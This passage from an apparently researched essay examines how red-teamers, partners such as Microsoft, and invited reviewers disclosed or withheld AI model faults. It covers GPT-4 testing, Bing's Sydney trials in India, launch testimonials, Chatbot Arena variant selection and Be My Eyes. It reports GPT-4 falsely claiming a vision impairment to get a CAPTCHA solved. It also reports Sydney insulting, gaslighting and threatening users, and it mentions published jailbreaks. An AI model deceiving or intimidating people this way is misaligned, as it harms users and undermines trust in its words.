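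Other testers were critical too. Roya Pakzad, who studies technology and human rights, found that GPT-4 invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English, and that later versions still stereotyped marginalised groups. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only tester from Africa, also described prejudiced answers. Paul Röttger, who had tested the model for harmful content, called the potential for safety risks "massive" in an interview with Smith (2023), *'The risk surface is massive'*. But many of the testers Murgia interviewed thought OpenAI had done a rigorous job, and several who worked on security had seen the model become considerably safer during the tests.

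Aviv Ovadya, a researcher then at Harvard, wrote in a magazine essay quoted in Futurism's *How About a Break?* that working on GPT-4 had taught him that "red teaming alone is not enough". In Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says*, he said that red-teaming mostly protects the system, but much of the harm from a model like GPT-4 would fall on public institutions and on people's trust in what they read. He proposed "violet teaming", in which the people who protect those institutions would get the technology early and use it to build defences.

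The testers were more guarded about their methods, and none of those contacted by Gaulkin (2023) for *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* gave details of specific tests involving weapons. But Lauren Kahn, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations who had spent about 10 hours with the model, said her general impression was that it wasn't very scary. Sarah Shoker, who led this part of the work at OpenAI, said the company had published few examples about weapons because it wanted to inform honest readers without helping dangerous ones.

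The red-teamers could describe what GPT-4 did wrong, at least in general terms, and say that OpenAI's testing was inadequate. It is not known whether they needed the company's permission. Murgia interviewed Labenz, among others, in the spring of 2023, but her article does not quote him, and his dismissal did not become public for another seven months.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI published much of what the red team found. The system card shows harmful answers from the early model beside the released model's replies to the same prompts, and most of those replies are refusals. It reports that GPT-4 could save several hours for someone researching nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and could point them to companies more likely to break US export rules. It also reports that the testers could not get the model to design new biochemical substances, and that its longer answers tended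 to contain mistakes.

One of the best-known examples came from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found that it could not. But during one task, the model asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. OpenAI added that the centre had not tested the final model, which was better at some of the relevant skills.

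OpenAI calculated that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content, but it also called its safeguards brittle in some cases and printed two jailbreaks that worked on the released model. It admitted that its testers came mostly from English-speaking Western countries and that the way it chose them probably favoured the risks that academics and AI companies already worried about.

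John Burden, a Cambridge researcher who was not on the red team, told Gaulkin that he had not seen such a concrete account of a model's dangers before. He also warned that internal testing can put pressure on an organisation to "shove things under the rug".

The system card gives much less detail about how OpenAI dealt with its testers. It rarely identifies who made a finding, and it does not record what the testers recommended or which of their warnings OpenAI rejected. It lists Labenz in the acknowledgements without indicating that he left early. OpenAI did state there that taking part was not an endorsement of its plans, so it did not present the 41 people as supporters of the release.

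### Enforcement or suppression

OpenAI had an ordinary reason to remove Labenz, because he had described an unreleased product to several people outside the company. It also had a safety argument for secrecy. Forecasters it had recruited predicted that publicising GPT-4 more quietly would reduce the pressure on other developers to race, and Labenz attributes much the same worry about racing to the colleague who reported him. The contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025 would have forbidden conversations like his without approval, but Labenz may have agreed to different terms in 2022.

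His conversation with the board member was hardly a leak, because the board's job was to supervise OpenAI's management. OpenAI could have ended his access and still encouraged the board member to hear him out. If the staff instead told the board member that the tester was untrustworthy, they were discrediting a critic of their work to the person looking into his criticism. That would be suppression, even if they had good grounds for removing him.

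The evidence for this is thin, however. Labenz reported a message and what he believed was the reason for it. The staff may sincerely have thought him indiscreet, and by his own account he had told outsiders about the model. The board member also had the warning by then and promised to keep investigating, but nobody has said publicly what came of that.

The dismissal is probably best described as ordinary enforcement that also cut off a warning. OpenAI published striking examples of the early model's behaviour about five months after Labenz left, but it kept the disagreement private. Readers of the system card could not know that one of the most active testers thought OpenAI's control over its models was falling behind, or that staff had declined to tell him what conditions GPT-4 had to meet.

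The phishing prompt comes closer to concealment. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 could write convincing phishing messages when given background on the target. It also said it had trained its models to refuse malicious requests of this kind, but if Labenz is right, the released model accepted a very blatant one for months. From March 2023 he could have shown this on the public version without revealing anything confidential. He stayed quiet partly to avoid helping criminals and partly because he did not want to upset OpenAI, and the second reason would have applied even if he had never signed a contract.

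OpenAI expanded its outside testing for later models, as Labenz had urged. In November 2024, four of its staff published what the company had learned in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that red-teaming must go together with thresholds set by outsiders and with accountability for the risks it uncovers. Labenz had raised a similar point two years earlier when he asked what conditions GPT-4 had to meet. Ahmad and colleagues also list the limitations of red-teaming, including its cost, the distress it can cause testers and the commercial advantage that early access may give them. The list does not cover testers who believe the company is ignoring a warning. Labenz suggested that governments should stop developers from cutting off red-teamers who report concerns.

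## Bing's chatbot in India: early users' complaints and Microsoft's account

Labenz's firm was a small customer with a preview of GPT-4. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest partner, got an early version of the same model in the summer of 2022 and had far more power over how it was used. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and could build the model into its own products, including the search engine Bing. That autumn it tested a chatbot on ordinary Bing users in India, some of whom complained publicly about the chatbot's behavior toward them.

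Microsoft also had a formal say in whether OpenAI's models were safe to release. The two companies ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft described in a document that AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* dates to 26 October 2023. They had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or before a "downstream deployment", such as its use in another company's product. They set up the board's procedures in 2021, when no law required them, and Microsoft wrote that the companies had used these procedures for GPT-4. A warning raised with the board would reach people who could act on it but would stay inside the two companies.

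The public learned about the Indian tests slowly, and not in the order in which things happened.

| Date | What happened | When the public could know |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | Microsoft starts testing a Bing chat feature, code-named Sydney, in India | February 2023, though a few people had come across Sydney in 2021 |
| 2022 | Microsoft tests an early GPT-4 on Bing in India | June 2024, as an allegation that Microsoft denied; Microsoft had confirmed it by April 2026 |
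| 23 November 2022 | A user posts Sydney's hostile replies on Microsoft's support forum | The same day, but the post attracted no wide attention until 20 February 2023 |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI warns Microsoft against rushing the new Bing | Later in 2023, through a newspaper report |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft launches the new Bing to a limited group | The same day |
| Mid-February 2023 | Journalists and other users publish hostile conversations | Immediately |
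| 17 February 2023 | Microsoft limits the length of conversations | Immediately |

### The complaints on the forum

A user called Deepa Gupta wrote the November post a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Mollman (2023) reports in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* that Sydney turned rude after Gupta compared it to a robot. When Gupta mentioned reporting it, the chatbot replied, "No one will listen to you or believe you." When Gupta suggested sharing screenshots, it said that would be futile and called Gupta "either delusional or paranoid".

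Other users added to the thread. According to Futurism, in an exchange dated 5 December the chatbot insisted that Parag Agrawal still ran Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought in October, and accused the user of spreading disinformation. It dismissed a tweet from Musk as a forgery. A second user claimed to have had access from the second week of December to the first week of January. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* quotes one of the chatbot replies this user posted, a list of comparisons that ended "You are human, and I am bot."

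Neither Mollman nor Futurism could confirm that the transcripts were genuine, and Microsoft did not comment when Mollman asked about Gupta's. But the transcripts closely resemble what journalists saw in February, and someone writing in November could not have copied those later conversations. Microsoft has also confirmed that it was testing Sydney in India.

These users had more freedom than the testers OpenAI hired. There is no sign that they had signed an NDA, and they could publish whatever the chatbot told them. According to Warren's *Microsoft has been secretly testing its Bing chatbot ‘Sydney’ for years*, a notice warned them that the feature was experimental. But they had no one at Microsoft who understood the complaint. One user wrote that the bot should be removed or completely fixed. According to Semafor, the support agent answering questions on the forum was baffled and asked,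 "Is this regarding a Bing issue?"

A paid red-teamer who found the same behaviour would normally have had a contact at the developer. The forum users had only a help desk, whose staff apparently did not know the product existed. They also could not easily have interested a newspaper, since few people outside the industry had used a chatbot like this and the public did not know the name Sydney.

### How the post came to light

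On 8 February, the day after the launch, Jordi Ribas, the executive in charge of Bing, told the Associated Press that Sydney was an early prototype that Microsoft had tried in India and other smaller markets. He said there had not been time to remove every trace of the name before the launch, as reported in Khaosod English's *AI Search Engines Can Now Chat With Us, but Glitches Abound* (2023). A careful reader could therefore have known about the Indian tests without knowing that users had complained.

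The new Bing then behaved similarly in front of a larger audience. It told Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, that it loved him and that he was not happily married. It also threatened to blackmail a philosophy professor. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day, and the chatbot began to end conversations when people asked about its feelings. WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* describes executives on "high alert".

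On 20 February, Ben Schmidt, who worked at the data-mapping company Nomic, posted a link to Gupta's complaint on the social network Mastodon. Gary Marcus heard about it the next day and at first took it for a hoax. His article *What did they know, and when did they know it?* describes how he traced it to the original on Microsoft's website, where it had been for 89 days. By then people had a name to search for and a famous set of transcripts to compare with the complaint.

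### Microsoft's explanation

Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, wrote on Twitter that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team seemed to have missed some cases.

Parakhin's account of the fault is plausible. Language models continue the text they are given, so a long quarrel tends to produce more quarrelling. He added that the model could lose track of who had said what. After several rude messages from a user, it might start predicting the user's next insult instead of writing a reply. Most people asked Bing only one to three questions at a time, so a fault that appeared mainly in long conversations would have been rare. Parakhin said the team had been concentrating on accuracy, security and responsible-AI issues, and had only recently discovered how far long conversations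 could drift.

Microsoft could also say it had been cautious. It had tried the feature in a few countries before launching it elsewhere, and it released even the February version only to selected users. Its spokeswoman Caitlin Roulston told The Verge that Sydney was an old code name for a feature "based on earlier models" and that the Indian tests had helped inform the new Bing. If the model had changed since November, the team had some reason to expect that old complaints no longer applied.

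Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such problems would be "impossible to discover in the lab". *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that Yusuf Mehdi, another Microsoft executive, also argued for testing in public. But Microsoft had already tested Sydney outside the lab, and ordinary users had reported the problem on a website that the company ran. Their experience supports the argument for testing with real users, and also makes it harder to accept that Microsoft could not have known about the problem before February.

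The Decoder and Marcus both concluded that Microsoft had known. That is fair if it means the company had the information, but it is less certain that anyone who decided on the launch had read it. Semafor's reporter was willing to forgive executives for overlooking a few forum posts, but not for being surprised that a chatbot could misbehave. In 2016, Microsoft had withdrawn its Twitter chatbot, Tay, within a day after it began posting racist messages.

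On the public evidence, Microsoft's failure to read the complaints looks more like negligence than concealment, because it could only have concealed problems it knew about. It could easily have told its support staff what Sydney was and asked them to forward any complaint that mentioned it. It also could have limited the length of conversations before the launch as easily as it did in February, when the change took days.

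### OpenAI's warning

Dotan and Seetharaman (2023) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Microsoft and OpenAI Forge Awkward Partnership As Tech's New Power Couple* that OpenAI's staff warned Microsoft early that year about releasing a chatbot built on an unreleased version of GPT-4 without training it further. The staff said it would take time to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses, but Microsoft went ahead with the release.

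This warning weakens the claim that Microsoft was taken by surprise. OpenAI had told the company that strange answers were likely and what would make them rarer, so Microsoft could have expected them without predicting the chatbot's declarations of love to Roose. Days before the launch, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had assured the public that the company's researchers, engineers and policy experts had studied the potential harms and worked on ways to reduce them. That may well have been true, but readers could not know that the model's developer thought it needed more work.

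The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI had a commercial interest in the advice it gave. The two companies' sales teams sometimes competed for the same customers, and a slower Bing release would have left more of the market to ChatGPT. Some Microsoft executives had themselves had misgivings about the timing of ChatGPT's launch, which OpenAI told them about only a few weeks in advance. Still, OpenAI's warning described the failures that followed quite accurately.

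OpenAI did not make the warning public at the time. It had good technical grounds for concern, but Microsoft was its main investor and was about to present OpenAI's technology publicly. People who joined the waiting list for the new Bing learned about the disagreement months later, if at all.

### The model and the safety board

A more serious allegation emerged in June 2024 in a *New York Times* report by Roose, in which nine current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of recklessness and secrecy. Microsoft had allegedly tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told the newspaper that the Indian tests had not involved GPT-4. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* also noted the denial.

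The *Wall Street Journal* returned to the matter in March 2025 in an account of Sam Altman's dismissal. According to Windows Central's summary, Microsoft had released the test without the joint board's approval, and one of OpenAI's independent directors learned about it from an employee after a meeting of OpenAI's own board. Altman had attended that meeting but had not mentioned the test.

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a longer investigation in the *New Yorker* on 6 April 2026 (Semafor, *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*, 2026). They drew on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, they identified the director as Tasha McCauley and reported that OpenAI had advised against the Indian test. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, told them the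 breach had been "kind of completely ignored".

Microsoft has confirmed that it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Accounts disagree about when it first confirmed this, but it was after the June 2024 denial and no later than the coverage of the *New Yorker* investigation in April 2026. For at least part of that time, then, the company's public position on which model it had given Indian users was false. The reported confirmation covers only the model, so the evidence that Microsoft lacked the board's approval still comes from the journalists and their sources.

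The review requirement, as Microsoft described it in 2023, covers a model's first release as well as its use in other products. That leaves Microsoft little room to argue that a small trial in one country was not a "deployment" and needed no review, since the trial released the chatbot to people in India. But Microsoft gave that description a year after the test, and the companies may have understood their rules differently in 2022. Microsoft's statement that the board had reviewed GPT-4 could also be true of the February launch, even if the earlier trial went ahead without review.

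It is also unclear how much Altman knew at the meeting. Madhyamam reports that he failed to mention the test, but also that Microsoft did not tell OpenAI's leadership about it, in which case he may not have known. The second report is hard to reconcile with the claim that OpenAI had advised against the test, unless that advice came from staff who did not pass it on, or Microsoft went ahead without telling OpenAI.

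Nobody has established which model insulted Gupta. Roulston's phrase "earlier models" would cover the older systems that Microsoft used when the tests began, but could also include an early version of GPT-4. If it was GPT-4, a member of the public described one of its worst faults on an open forum almost four months before OpenAI released it, while the people OpenAI had recruited to find such faults were discussing them in private. Gupta had no way to know which model it was, and users who do not know which model they are testing cannot warn others who are about to adopt it.

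### What the partner had to lose

Microsoft knew more than any other outsider about how OpenAI's new model behaved with the public. It ran the service, hosted the complaints, received OpenAI's warning and knew, or could have found out, which model it had used and whether the safety board had approved it. It also had the most to lose by disclosing any of this. Smaller partners may keep quiet to protect their access to a model, but Microsoft had built its biggest challenge to Google in years around this one. At the launch, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Announcing that test users in India had found the chatbot abusive would have spoiled the launch.

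The safety board was supposed to make up for this by letting each company check the other. This could work only if Microsoft submitted the model and OpenAI was prepared to object when Microsoft did not. Both companies stood to gain from a successful Bing. McCauley learned the information informally from an employee, much as Labenz had taken his worries to a director a few months earlier.

The TechCrunch article *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* describes the Indian deployment as one of the red flags that led OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman in November 2023. McCauley later testified that the directors had doubted whether Altman was open enough with them for them to do their job.

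Microsoft's denial in 2024 is harder to explain. By then GPT-4 had been on sale for more than a year, so the company no longer had a launch or a technical secret to protect. Shaw may have repeated in good faith what colleagues told him. If so, Microsoft had tested an unreleased model on the public and, two years later, could not accurately tell its spokesman which model it was.

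## Commercial partners and invited developers at model launches

Microsoft was an unusually powerful partner, but much smaller companies and invited reviewers have similar reasons to keep quiet about a model's faults. They already have a commercial incentive to praise it, so nobody has to threaten them or buy their silence.

### Why customers with early access keep quiet

Suppose a company that sells tax software gets a new model three weeks before its release. It builds an assistant on the model and finds that the model invents a deduction in about one tax return in 200. The company will almost certainly tell the model's developer, because it wants a fix before its customers run into the problem, but it has much less reason to tell anyone else.

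Early access lets the tax company launch its assistant on the day the model comes out, when its rivals are only starting to build theirs. The developer usually has no duty to offer early access again or to explain why it has left someone out. The tax company cannot know how the developer would react to public criticism, and it would lose this head start if the developer stopped inviting it.

By publishing the fault, the company would also be criticising its own product. Customers who read that the model invents deductions will ask whether the assistant does too. If the company has written software that catches the false deductions, publishing the fault would give away its advantage over rivals who have not noticed them.

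Praise, however, can earn the tax company free advertising. Developers often quote early customers in the post that announces a model, where many of the company's potential clients will see the praise. Developers are unlikely to include a complaint that the model invented deductions.

The developer also decides whom to invite. It has good reasons to prefer companies that use its models heavily and send useful feedback, as Labenz's firm did before OpenAI gave it a preview of GPT-4. But such companies tend to be enthusiasts already, so even if they were all completely frank, they would give a more favorable picture than a random sample of users.

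Finally, the company cannot be sure that the released model will have the fault. If it warns the public about a problem the developer has already fixed, it looks careless and has annoyed a partner needlessly. Waiting for the release is safer, but by then ordinary customers are using the model and the warning is less useful.

These pressures affect what a partner tells the public much more than what it tells the developer. Early access can therefore work well as quality control while the public learns almost nothing about the failures found.

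The developer may not need its partners to report anything, because it can see patterns across their conversations that no single tester can. Before releasing a version of GPT-4 that could interpret images, OpenAI let more than a thousand people try it over three months. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the company analysed a sample of their traffic from July and August to see how they used the model for medical advice, identifying people and breaking CAPTCHAs.

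### Windsurf's loss of Claude

Commercial partners have reason to fear losing access. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew almost all of its Claude 3.x models from Windsurf, a company whose software helps programmers write code. Windsurf had been recommending Claude to its users. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reports that Windsurf had less than a week's notice.

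Windsurf could still get some capacity from other suppliers, but not enough to meet demand. It stopped offering Claude models directly to people on free and trial plans, who could then use them only with their own access key. To compensate, it temporarily cut the price of a competing model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, by a quarter.

None of Anthropic's stated reasons involved criticism. The main one, Anthropic co-founder and chief science officer Jared Kaplan confirmed, was OpenAI's plan to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, which Bloomberg had reported days earlier. Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and that Anthropic was short of computing capacity. According to Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025), he wanted to concentrate on customers who would "sustainably" be working with the company.

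Anthropic's decision is easy to understand, since few businesses would willingly supply a competitor. But Techzine points out that Windsurf was still independent, as far as anyone publicly knew. It had lost most of its supply from Anthropic because of a reported deal that neither side had confirmed. Windsurf was already relying on a rival before the takeover reports, because its product competed with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool.

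Windsurf was buying access to models that were already on sale, and a company previewing an unreleased model has an even weaker claim to continued access. Nothing suggests that Anthropic would treat an honest critic the same way, but a partner that discovers something unflattering might reasonably wonder whether publishing it would make the relationship look less sustainable.

Windsurf complained publicly, but only after it had lost most of what it could have protected by staying silent. It said that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity and that Anthropic's conduct would "harm many in the industry".

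### Testimonials in launch posts

Companies that keep their access may appear in the developer's announcement. Anthropic's launch post for Claude Fable 5, an earlier 2026 model, had a section of customer feedback on how well the model had done in the customers' own pre-release tests. The post also described misbehaviour such as deception as low, but that evidence came from Anthropic's own automated assessment.

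The pattern continued in November 2026 with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the testimonials in the launch post. The first group praised Mythos 5.2 for solving problems and finding issues that other models missed, and for understanding what users wanted. Later ones praised its exceptional performance. Mowshowitz, who reviews most major models, mentions no complaints among them. He believes that AI wrote the statements, though he finds them more substantial than they used to be. He offers no proof, and a customer may sincerely agree with words that a model drafted. But if he is right, readers can learn little from the customers' choice of words.

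Testimonials like these can all be true and still reveal little about a model's faults. If 60 companies try a model, the developer can print the same dozen glowing quotations whether 50 companies are delighted or only 15. To tell these situations apart, a reader would need to know how many companies tried the model and what the others thought of it.

Most readers probably allow for the fact that a launch post is an advertisement, but they may still treat the customers in it as independent witnesses because those customers work for other companies. A partner with no stake in the developer may have a large stake in the launch going well.

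### The GPT-5 preview

OpenAI used its early testers in its advertising when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, disclosed that OpenAI had invited him to its headquarters for a "preview event" and had him sign an NDA and a video release waiver. He suspected the event was about either GPT-5 or the company's open-weight models.

The other guests were Claire Vo, Theo Browne, Ben Hylak and Shawn Wang. OpenAI gave all five early access to the new models and paid them to experiment for a couple of hours while a professional crew filmed them. It then published an edited video on YouTube. Most of Willison's appearances in it were about his habit of asking models to draw pelicans.

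Willison does not suggest that OpenAI told anyone what to say, and he could explain the arrangement openly once the model was public. But OpenAI had chosen the guests and would decide what to do with the footage, so if a guest had found a serious fault on camera, viewers might never have known.

Browne, who makes YouTube videos about programming and AI, loved GPT-5, but many of his viewers did not, and some called him a shill. According to Birchtree's *Don't learn the wrong lesson*, he responded with a video saying that the GPT-5 then on sale differed from the one he had tested. He denied that taking part in the launch had affected his judgement.

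Birchtree's author thinks Browne was sincere but mistaken about this last point. People who already like a product, and who then visit the company and appear in its marketing, are likely to come away liking it more. He admits that this happens to him too, and that he was far more excited recording a podcast in a special room at an Apple conference than he would have been on an ordinary call. A reviewer can honestly hold an opinion that the event helped to form, which seems a more realistic account of the conflict of interest than bribery.

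### Early praise and users' complaints

OpenAI released GPT-5 to the public on 7 August. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* reports that it "landed with a thud" despite praise from early testers. Users posted examples of the model making simple mistakes in mathematics and geography. Many were also angry that OpenAI had removed older models without warning. A Reddit post accusing the company of a "bait-and-switch" got 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

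The early testers probably did not hide the model's faults. One fault arose at launch, so people who had tried the model weeks earlier could not have seen it. GPT-5 was a collection of models, some fast and some that reasoned at length before answering. In ChatGPT, software called a router chose which model answered each question. The router failed for part of the launch period, so questions that needed careful reasoning could go to a weaker model. In a post that Willison reproduced, Altman said this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

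They also had little chance to foresee the anger over losing GPT-4o, the model that many users missed most, because an afternoon with the new model could not show them how people would react to losing an old one. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o, and others had become emotionally attached to it.

The choice of testers probably mattered too, because a group can give a misleading impression even if nobody in it exaggerates. Axios judged that GPT-5 was at its best in coding, especially in turning an idea into a website or app. The people at the filmed session were developers, who were well placed to notice that strength but less likely to find out how the model handled a geography question from someone on a free account.

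Some early testers criticised the product after its release. Hylak, one of the five at the filmed session, wrote, "chatgpt is really bad right now, no idea how they let it happen" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-5s Are Alive*), though he still called GPT-5 a fantastic model when used with the right software. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, had used the model before release and thought it "a very big deal". Two days after the launch, he warned that people who did not pay to choose their model would sometimes get "one of the worst AIs available" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

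Neither man had to withdraw his praise, because the best version of GPT-5 was good. Understanding AI's reviewer found it the most capable model he had ever used, though it still had some rough edges and wasn't the breakthrough people expected. Mowshowitz thought it was good but not great, and that OpenAI had botched the launch.

Within days, OpenAI promised to bring back GPT-4o for paying users, raise their usage limits and show which model was answering. It did so because of complaints from ordinary users, of whom ChatGPT had about 700 million a week. These users had no privileged access to lose by complaining, and they were using the version that OpenAI had released.

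### The version that reviewers saw

Browne's explanation for his enthusiasm is hard to check. OpenAI may have changed the model after his session, or he may have accessed the same model in a different way. Hylak noted that GPT-5 behaved differently in ChatGPT and through the API, which lets other companies' software use the model. Someone watching Browne's first video couldn't tell whether either had happened.

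In November 2026, OpenAI gave a similar explanation for criticism of GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company promised better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, the units of text used to measure a model's work. Some early testers found that using fewer tokens did not necessarily save time. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports their complaints that the models got stuck in unproductive loops, gave up on tasks too soon and wrote summaries that were hard to follow. One tester reported that a software project performed worse after days of attempted improvements.

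The same group praised Astra for spotting problems other models had missed and for its unconventional solutions. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three or four days before launch, and that some reviewers had missed them. He accepted that the models' creative taste and ease of use still needed work.

This is good evidence that early access does not always stop reviewers from criticising a model. The complaint about the damaged project links to an X account called "theo", which appears to be Browne's. If so, Browne publicly criticised a new OpenAI model 15 months after his viewers had called him a shill over GPT-5. Independent reviewers depend on the companies that give them access, but also on their audiences, who can leave if they feel misled.

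These faults were also fairly safe to criticise. A reviewer can complain that a coding tool wastes time without accusing anyone of endangering the public, and users would have discovered the loops themselves within days. The episode does not show whether the same people would have publicly reported a more damaging fault.

Sottiaux's reply may well have been accurate, but it left readers unsure which criticisms still applied. Reviewers could help by stating when they used a model and, if the developer tells them, which snapshot they had, and developers could give them the final version in time to repeat their tests.

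### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

Sometimes the public tests an unreleased model without knowing it. On Chatbot Arena, a website founded in 2023, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The votes produce a leaderboard that journalists and AI companies follow closely. Some companies also used the site to test unreleased models under false names.

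Singh, Nan and colleagues examined this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). They combined records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find the hidden models, they also collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025, including the models' answers about their own identity. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Including the Arena's separate leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories.

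The Arena let companies test several variants privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. This inflates the published score even if the variants are equally good, because scores depend partly on luck, such as which visitors vote and which opponents come up. Similarly, one roll of a die averages 3.5, but the higher of two rolls averages about 4.5.

The Arena calculates its scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from wins and losses against others of varying strength. The method assumes that the results it uses are an unbiased sample. If a company tests N variants and their estimated strengths are β̂₁ to β̂ₙ, the published score is the largest of these estimates. As long as the scores vary at all and N is at least 2:

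E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂ₙ)] > E[β̂ₖ] for every variant k

The winner's expected score is higher than that of any variant chosen in advance, and testing more variants widens the gap.

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. They submitted two copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B without telling the Arena that they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four models from other companies or laboratories could fit between them on the leaderboard. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the difference could easily have been due to chance. A company that kept only the higher score would still have gained four places.

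They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine other models between them. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and choosing the better of two candidates is normal in product development. The objection is that a few companies can make that choice using the same leaderboard that then ranks them.

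The size of the advantage in practice is less certain. The researchers could not see the scores of Meta's private variants. Their simulations also give inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google and had its own models on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, and said they began the study after noticing that the Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models to visitors unusually rarely.

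Cohere's researchers raised that problem with the Arena's organisers in November 2024. The next month, the organisers published a policy committing them to show models at a consistent rate. Singh and colleagues believe their questions partly prompted it, but say they continued to see large differences. They asked the Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants, and to set a public limit, such as three, on how many variants a company could test at once. They also credited the organisers with running a valuable public service under heavy demands, and thought some of the problems had built up through concessions to large providers.

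A company could learn from Arena visitors' votes which variants people disliked and keep that information private. The visitors could not object, since they did not know whose model they had rejected or that it was a candidate for release. They also could not be sure that the leaderboard version was the one available to the public, because the Arena did not guarantee a match.

The companies also got data that could help them train their next models. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on a test that closely follows the Arena's rankings rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third.

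Withholding scores is closer to selective advertising than to concealing a safety failure, because people often vote for the answer they find more pleasant, and a low score doesn't usually indicate a danger that the public needs to know about. But withholding scores could hide something more serious if visitors voted against a variant because it gave them bad advice.

### The blind testers of Be My Eyes

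Some early users found serious faults that became public. Be My Eyes is a Danish company whose app connects blind people with sighted volunteers who describe what a phone's camera shows. In March 2023, it began working with OpenAI on Be My AI, which used GPT-4 instead of volunteers to describe photographs.

Be My Eyes had strong commercial reasons to be enthusiastic. In a quotation on OpenAI's web page *Be My Eyes*, the company said it had seen "unparalleled performance" in the short time it had had access. One of its executives said he had run about 1,000 tests himself without any hallucinations, answers in which the model makes something up.

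Nearly 200 blind and partially sighted people then tried the tool between March and early August and found hallucinations. One reported that the model had "very confidently" described a menu item that was not on the menu. Others worried that it made basic errors in the same matter-of-fact tone. OpenAI published these complaints in its system card when it released the feature more widely that September. It added that the errors had become rarer and less severe during the trial, and that Be My Eyes warned people not to rely on the tool to read prescriptions, check for allergens or cross the street.

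The testers also complained about a deliberate restriction. They wanted the model to describe people's faces, which a sighted person can see by looking around, but OpenAI limited this because of privacy and the risk of bias. Jonathan Mosen, a blind podcaster in New Zealand who had demonstrated the tool on his show, noticed when it stopped describing faces. Press coverage of his experience included Deccan Herald's *OpenAI worries about what its chatbot will say about people's faces*.

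Users became angry enough that Be My Eyes had to respond. David Redmond, who wrote about the dispute for an Irish organisation for blind people, thought the reaction had become "a bit irrational" but did not call the anger unjustified. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) told users that the missing descriptions were "frustrating and disappointing", but also called OpenAI's privacy concerns legitimate. The criticism was mild, but a small company was publicly expressing disappointment with the supplier of its most important new product, a week before OpenAI published the system card.

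Several things made this easier than it would be for the tax company. The testers had a personal reason to report errors, since they could order the wrong meal or take the wrong medicine if the model was mistaken, and they were not building a business on it. The trial was also too large to manage quietly. By September it had grown to 16,000 people, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. At least some testers, like Mosen, could talk about the tool publicly during the trial.

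Be My Eyes needed its blind users' trust more than a flawless launch. If it had oversold the tool and someone had been hurt, it could have lost the community it existed to serve. It also sought out critics. Its announcement, *Four Leading Brands and The National Federation of the Blind*, said it was giving early access to the federation, a major organisation of blind people, which would "help keep us honest" and provide "blunt feedback".

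OpenAI's attitude also mattered. A key goal it had set for the trial was to learn how to release the model responsibly. Publishing the complaints did it fairly little harm, since it could show that the model had improved and could defend its restriction on faces. Publishing complaints about a fault it had ignored or could not fix would have tested its openness more.

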